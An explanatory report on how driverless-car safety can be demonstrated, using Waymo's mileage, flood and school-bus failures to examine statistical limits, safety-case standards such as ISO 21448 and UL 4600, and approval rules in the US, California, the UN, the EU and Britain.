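In 2016, the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, estimated how far driverless cars would have to go to demonstrate a low fatality rate. Its best-known figure, 275 million miles, appears to be the distance needed to show a rate close to the human average, since three divided by 275 million is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Live in the Future makes a stronger claim, describing it as the distance needed to show a rate 20% below that of human drivers. With the 2024 US rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, given in Skeptic's *Driverless Cars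 and Human Error*, the distance would be about 252 million miles.

The problem was known well before 2016. Ladkin (2025) complained in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety engineers, that RAND had left out two aerospace papers published on it almost 25 years earlier.

When Waymo was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average US driver. This year, Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week, enough to cover RAND's figure of 275 million miles in about 16 months. Its total must have passed that figure in July.

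But that figure holds only if nobody dies over that distance. A car with half the human fatality rate would still have a 78% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference.

### Thirty-four floods

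Floods are much harder to assess this way, because most miles contain none. Suppose a car meets a flood it can't cross once in 5 million miles, an invented rate because nobody has measured the real one. Waymo's published record reached 170 million miles at the end of 2025, which would include 34 such floods. If the cars had handled all 34 correctly, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of 8.8% on the failure rate per flood, and the exact formula gives 8.4%. Even a car that drove into one flood in 12 would have about a 5% chance of handling all 34 correctly.

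At 271 million miles, there would be 54 encounters and the bound would be 5.4%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the fleet would need about 3,000 encounters, or 15 billion miles. That would take 75 years at 50 million miles a quarter.

With 33 successes and one failure, the upper bound rises from 8.4% to about 13%. Waymo's real record includes failures, as the San Antonio recall shows, but the number of floods its cars handled correctly is not public.

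The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent, but floods cluster in storms. If all 34 happened during five storms, and conditions within each storm were so similar that the cars would either all succeed or all fail, there would be only five independent trials. Five successes in five trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%.

### Adding up miles from different software and cities

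Waymo combines miles from all its software versions. It argues that car-safety researchers often group products this way, even when they come from different manufacturers, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. Combining the miles is reasonable when calculating an average, since each update leaves most of the system's driving skill intact.

Millions of safe miles are much weaker evidence about a particular fault. Waymo's failure to stay stopped for school buses appeared with one software release in August 2025, so tens of millions of earlier miles could not have revealed it. If the current version has driven 20 million miles, it would have met only four floods at the invented rate of one per 5 million miles. Even if it handled all four safely, its chance of failing in a flood could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Floods met by earlier versions are also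 evidence if the relevant software hasn't changed, but outsiders can't tell whether it has.

Waymo's data also cover only five areas, and San Antonio, where the current swept a car into a creek, is not one of them. None of the five gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways, where cars entered closed lanes. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has yet to start service.

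Even when the data includes a serious fault, the average may barely change. Suppose Waymo's cars met one impassable flood every 5 million miles, drove into all of them, and injured somebody one time in ten. This would add 0.02 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's current 0.67. Against the benchmark of 3.77, the reduction would fall from 82.2% to 81.7%. Passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone doesn't change these figures.

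### The case for judging by total harm

Many supporters of driverless cars argue that road safety is about reducing deaths and injuries, and that Waymo's cars already do this. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent one serious-injury crash about every eight days. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) reports that Jonathan Slotkin has compared the results to a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works. Stopping such a trial lets patients in the comparison group get the treatment too. By the same logic, delaying driverless cars leaves people exposed to the risks of human driving.

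In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the association's head, Jonathan Adkins, objects that the public expects driverless cars to be "flawless" while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. In Smart Cities Dive, he adds that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by one viral video.

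Waymo responds to demands for more proof by citing a RAND model in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But the model assumes that the cars are already safer than people. A message in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also raises the ethical question of whether today's road users should bear a risk so that future ones can benefit.

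### The case against relying on the average

Philip Koopman accepts that being safer than human drivers on average matters, but treats it as one of several requirements. *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, by Yoshida and Koopman, calls fewer collisions per mile "table stakes", the minimum for taking part. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* counts passing a stopped school bus or blocking a fire engine as a safety incident even if nobody is hurt.

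Koopman is particularly concerned about what he calls risk hot-spots, where danger is concentrated in certain situations or on certain people. His examples in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* include negligent driving and the transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year, one of them a child at a school bus. If robotaxis replace those drivers and injure 20 people a year, four of them children at school buses, total injuries fall by 80% but injuries to children at school buses quadruple.

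Koopman, in *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, expects people to ask after each dramatic crash whether a human driver would have done better. He concedes in a comment that this isn't the best approach in purely utilitarian terms, but thinks society will demand it.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of the dispute is about facts. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* puts Waymo's serious-injury rate at about a tenth of that of human drivers. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote that it was not yet known whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash. The IIHS study makes that doubt hard to maintain for Waymo in the cities with enough data. Doubt is still justified about companies that don't publish their mileage,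 and about death rates.

People also disagree about which human drivers self-driving cars should be compared with. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human safety bar "way too low". Koopman (2024) notes that a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times as safe as a 16-year-old, so the meaning of "safer than a human" depends on the driver chosen. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. That makes it suitable for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but not for judging whether they drive as well as a careful person.

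A report by Impact NYC, which Miller quotes, compared Waymo with New York's for-hire drivers. It found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Miller rejects this finding, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's three serious crashes in 271 million miles. For the finding to hold, for-hire drivers would need to average more than 90 million miles between such crashes, while the benchmark for all drivers is about one every 5 million miles. Different definitions of a serious injury may partly explain the conflict.

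More data could settle these questions, but it can't settle whether 80 fewer injuries make up for three more injured children. Someone who counts only total harm will say they do, while someone who thinks a company must not expose children to a danger it knows about and could prevent will disagree, even with perfect statistics. Correlated failures also involve a value judgement. If 100 cars block streets during one storm, the delay to ambulances is a measurable harm that belongs in any total, but data can't determine whether one such day is worse than the same harm spread over 100 days.

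California's freeway ban shows that a regulator can act on a specific danger even when the average safety record is good. The ban did not affect service on city streets.

Restrictions can also lead to injuries if people drive instead. At the rates in Waymo's data, shifting a million miles from its cars to average human drivers adds about three injury crashes. On ordinary days, giving up those miles would avoid only 0.2 encounters with floods at the invented rate. In a storm with one flood every 10,000 miles, it would avoid 100, and many people would probably postpone their trips anyway. Pausing service during a storm is therefore much easier to justify than a permanent restriction, even if only total harm counts.

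## Safety cases and approval rules

A record of safe driving is weak evidence of how a car will handle rare conditions, and a company can't test its cars in conditions nobody has thought of. It can still make a safety case, in which it explains why it believes the remaining danger is small and shows its evidence to someone else. Engineering standards describe how to build a safety case. Who must see it, if anyone, depends on where the car drives.

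### Known and unknown hazards

Car engineers have long used the ISO 26262 standard for faults such as a broken sensor or a crashed computer. But a car can drive into a flood while every part works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers of this kind under the heading "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them. For water on the road, the four groups might contain these examples:

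| | Safe behaviour | Hazardous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car drives through a shallow puddle | The car detects deep water and enters it |
| **Unknown** | The car stops correctly for a burst water main that nobody tested | The car enters shallow water that hides a collapsed road |

Engineers fix known hazards and search for unknown ones with hazard analysis, simulation and road tests. Nobody can prove that every hazard has been found, so developers must instead argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and keep looking for hazards after launch. A software update can also introduce new unknown hazards, as Waymo's August 2025 release apparently did involving school buses.

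To decide what is acceptable, a developer needs a target. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving, or one in 10 million hours. Guidance in ISO 21448 shows how to turn a target for harm into a limit on hazardous behaviour:

rate of harm = *R* × *P*₁ × *P*₂ × *P*₃.

*R* is how often the car behaves hazardously, *P*₁ the chance that someone is exposed, *P*₂ the chance that nobody can prevent the harm, and *P*₃ the chance that the harm is as severe as assumed in the target.

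Suppose a company limits flood deaths to 1% of the EU figure, or 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. Suppose also that when a car enters deep water, someone is aboard half the time, that person can't get out of danger in a fifth of those cases, and a tenth of the people who can't get out die. Each entry into deep water then has a 1% chance of causing a death, so the car may enter deep water at most once in 10 million hours. At an average of 20 mph, that is once in 200 million miles.

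At Waymo's published mileage up to June 2026, the limit would allow one or two such entries. Floodwater trapped or carried away at least five of its cars between September 2025 and May 2026. The 1% share and the three chances are invented, so this doesn't prove the risk was unacceptable. But a company that had written down such a limit would have known its cars had exceeded it.

### From claims to evidence

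A safety case is the document that sets out this reasoning. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines it as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence intended to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers what a safety case for a driverless vehicle should contain.

In the argument, the company explains why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a company claims that its car stops for water deeper than 30 cm, and its evidence is 500 successful simulated tests. It has to explain why the simulated water resembles real water and why the tests cover the speeds and roads the car will encounter. If it can't, the 500 passes support only a claim about how the car behaves in the simulator.

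UL 4600 lists many topics that the developer must address or give a reason for leaving out, but it sets no minimum mileage or test score. It requires an assessment by people independent of those who wrote the safety case. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show that a claim or assumption in the case is no longer true.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for components that learn from data. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a step short of a full international standard. Engineers who follow it set safety requirements for the training and test data as well as for the network. For floods, they might require night scenes, both brown and clear water, and a measured depth for each pool. The FRED recordings from Brisbane could support a claim about detecting water but not about judging its depth, because they have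 no depth labels.

Engineers also have to look for weaknesses in the trained component and argue that their countermeasures are enough. This includes checking whether the component relies on proxies, such as a rule to stop only for brown water.

### A safety case for floodwater

Suppose the main claim is "the car does not enter untraversable water". No company has published a safety case for this, but one could rest on five smaller claims:

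| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Sign that the assumption is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restrictions keep most cars away from floods | Past floods replayed against the alerts and maps | Warnings arrive before the water | A car meets a flood before any alert |
| 2. The car detects water early enough to stop | Detection rates by distance, in real floods | Test water resembles real water | Detection at shorter range than in tests |
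| 3. The car treats water of doubtful depth as too deep | Pools of measured depth | Depth errors stay within the tested range | Measured depth differs from the estimate |
| 4. The car stops or turns away | Closed-loop tests at every permitted speed | The road has enough grip | Longer stopping distances in rain |
| 5. The car stays out until the way is clear | Long tests, including wrong remote advice | Staff can judge the water from the camera images | A car enters after advice to proceed |

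If claim 1 fails, harm can still be avoided, but only if claims 2 to 5 all hold. Suppose restrictions keep cars away from 90% of floods. At the other 10%, the car detects the water in time in 95% of cases, and when it does, it responds correctly 99% of the time. The car would then enter about 6% of the floods it meets, or 0.6% of all floods.

The 0.6% figure is reassuring only if restrictions and sensors don't fail together. In a sudden downpour, alerts come late and rain obscures the cameras. If restrictions keep cars away from only 20% of floods and sensors detect only 70% of the rest in time, the car enters about 25% of all floods. A good safety case would therefore assess sudden downpours separately.

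Monitoring can disprove a claim much faster than testing can prove it. Suppose the company claims that its cars enter at most one in 1,000 of the floods they encounter. Supporting that claim by driving alone would take the 3,000 encounters without an entry calculated earlier. If the claim were true, the chance of at least one entry in the first 50 floods would be about 5%. The chance of two or more would be about 0.1%, so the company should withdraw the claim after a second entry.

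However, a car that mistakes a flood for dry road won't report one. The company needs other signs, such as slipping wheels or motors working unusually hard on a level road, and reports from residents. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly proposes field monitoring in its sample case for a traffic-jam system, to detect when the car or its surroundings no longer behave as the model assumed.

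The same framework requires the system's injury rate, multiplied by a safety factor, to be lower than the rate for human drivers at each level of severity. Because this rate is an average, it would hardly change even if a car entered every flood it encountered.

Claim 4 was false for the software in the San Antonio car. Public evidence doesn't settle whether it is true of Waymo's updated software, because Waymo has published no tests that show that software stopping for deep water on a fast road. The amended recall report that NHTSA demanded in May has to describe the remedy, but a company can do that without including test results.

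Claims 2 and 3 are also hard to assess because Waymo has not published its detection distances or depth limit. There is more public evidence against claim 1. In Atlanta, water reached a car before any official alert.

### Who has to approve the car

The main approval systems differ most in what a company must show before launch:

| Rules | Approval before launch | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
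| US federal law | None for the driving system itself | In force |
| California | State permits for each stage | Revised rules adopted in April |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | National approval authority | Voted through in June, not yet in force |
| European Union | Type approval of the driving system | In force, amended in March |
| Britain | Type approval and authorisation | Full system expected in late 2027 |

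**United States.** Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but none sets operating limits for a driving system or requires tests in unfamiliar conditions. NHTSA can investigate after a problem appears and require a recall. Companies then file eight quarterly and three annual reports on how many units have received the remedy, but these reports don't track how well it works.

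Companies must also report certain crashes. NHTSA has asked for approval to continue this reporting for three more years with fewer requirements, to reduce the burden and focus on the information most critical to safety. Crash reports miss many failures in unfamiliar conditions, because a car can pass a school bus or enter a closed lane without hitting anything.

In California, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to carry the public. For light vehicles, the California DMV requires 50,000 miles of testing at each stage. It also requires a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations. At the invented rate of one impassable flood per 5 million miles, a car has about a 1% chance of meeting one in 50,000 miles. Test mileage can therefore reveal everyday problems, but evidence about floods has to come from the safety case.

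The state's older rules already required applicants to identify conditions in which their cars couldn't operate reliably, such as fog, wet roads and construction zones. According to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the new rules add reporting duties and let police issue notices when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Police can issue a notice even if there was no crash, so the department could learn about some of the missing failures. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

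The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted its regulation on 24 June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation becomes law six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. The earliest it can take effect is therefore the end of January 2027, which is later than the estimate of about a month in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

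The regulation requires a safety case for the system's intended operating limits, and the system must drive at least as safely as a competent human. Manufacturers must test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, then monitor their cars in service and report critical and other significant events. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said the rules depend more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits unforeseen conditions because nobody can write tests for them in advance, but the approval authority then has to judge the manufacturer's argument instead of a test score.

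Countries are still working out how to do this. Papers from October's meetings, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, show some of the difficulties:

- The UK found requirements that had no matching instructions for assessing them.
- Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems, whose failures investigators may be unable to reproduce or trace to a cause.
- The Netherlands proposed regulating AI through company processes, so that each update of a model would not need a new approval. This would speed up repairs, but it would also speed up the release of faults like the one that affected school buses.

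The European Commission presented tests of possible warning signs of a crash, using recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. Neither measure would reveal a car driving slowly into a flood on an empty road.

The same forum adopted a parallel global regulation under a treaty that the United States has joined. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of it, and must give notice and a reason if it can't. So far NHTSA has only begun to update its voluntary guidance, and the proposed topics include safety cases and work zones. Comments close in July 2027.

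The European Union's 2022 regulation has the most detailed rules on operating limits. A car must recognise the conditions it was designed for, anticipate when it is about to leave them, and stop safely when it reaches their limits. The listed conditions include rain, snow, fog and light, but not standing water. The list is open-ended, so a manufacturer can add water. If it doesn't, a car in a flood may still count as within its limits, in which case this rule wouldn't require it to stop.

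Cars must also cope with every "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenario within those limits. Manufacturers must create scenarios beyond the official list, and the regulation advises them to consider values more extreme than any on record. For an underpass, they could test water deeper than in any recorded flood there. The duty doesn't cover unforeseeable events, but floods after heavy rain would be hard to describe that way.

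The approval authority checks the safety argument through an audit, spot checks and tests. Each car must record events such as emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and requests to remote staff, along with the software version. Driving into water is not on the list of required events, so a car that does so without treating it as an emergency may not record it. Manufacturers must also have a system for reporting in-service data to the authority.

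At 20 mph, the EU's suggested death rate works out to 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, less than half the US average. By the 3/*n* rule, a company would need 600 million miles without a death to show from driving alone that its cars meet that rate. The regulation also has a serious gap for rare conditions because, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), it doesn't make clear how a developer should address anything beyond net accident statistics.

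*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026. Its main change was to remove the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines type approval, an authorisation to drive without a human, and regulation once the car is in use, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Each authorisation will specify where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself. Ten draft safety principles aim for cars to drive at least as safely as careful and competent humans, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Consultation on the principles closed in September.

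This standard is useful for unfamiliar conditions because an assessor can apply it to a single scene. A careful driver stops when they can't tell how deep the water is, however rarely that happens. But the final principles and detailed evidence requirements don't exist yet, so it's too early to tell how strictly officials will apply them to floods. Ministers will also use the principles each year to assess how authorised cars perform. The Act makes it a crime for companies to withhold or falsify certain safety information, which gives regulators some protection against a misleading safety case.

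### Waymo's safety case and its critics

Waymo published its approach in 2023. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises it as layered, dynamic and credible. Waymo identifies hazards separately in the system's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service, and sets acceptance criteria for each layer. These criteria can include avoiding incidents, completing trips and obeying traffic rules, so a car that passes a school bus illegally can fail even if it hits nobody.

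A "dynamic" safety case changes over time. It first covers the safety that engineers try to design into the system, then a prediction that the risk will be acceptable, and after launch a growing body of evidence. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes monitoring that checks whether cars still meet the measures on which Waymo based its approval. Waymo also reviews whether the case's arguments are reasonable and its evidence trustworthy, a process it calls a Case Credibility Assessment.

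The main criticism is that Waymo holds most of the evidence and makes the final decision itself. It has published its method, but not a complete safety case with the results for floods, school buses or closed lanes. Even outsiders who agree with the method therefore can't tell whether the car passed.

A developer can reply that a full safety case contains trade secrets and that few outsiders understand the system well enough to judge it. Waymo can also cite its crash record, but that record includes very few floods. Waymo could publish detection distances and pass rates for floods without revealing how its software works.

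Critics also want more outside audits, since a company that reviews its own safety case has an interest in approving it. California's DMV now requires a safety case, and the UN rules will let authorities demand audits or further tests. A regulator with few specialists may still depend on the developer's explanations. Under EU law, the manufacturer remains responsible for safety even after approval.

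Safety cases can fail, as one did for a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway. Supporters of safety cases can reply that this one was badly prepared, and that independent assessment and performance indicators exist to catch such mistakes. Those checks work only if the assessor can see the unfavourable evidence and someone has the authority to stop the cars.
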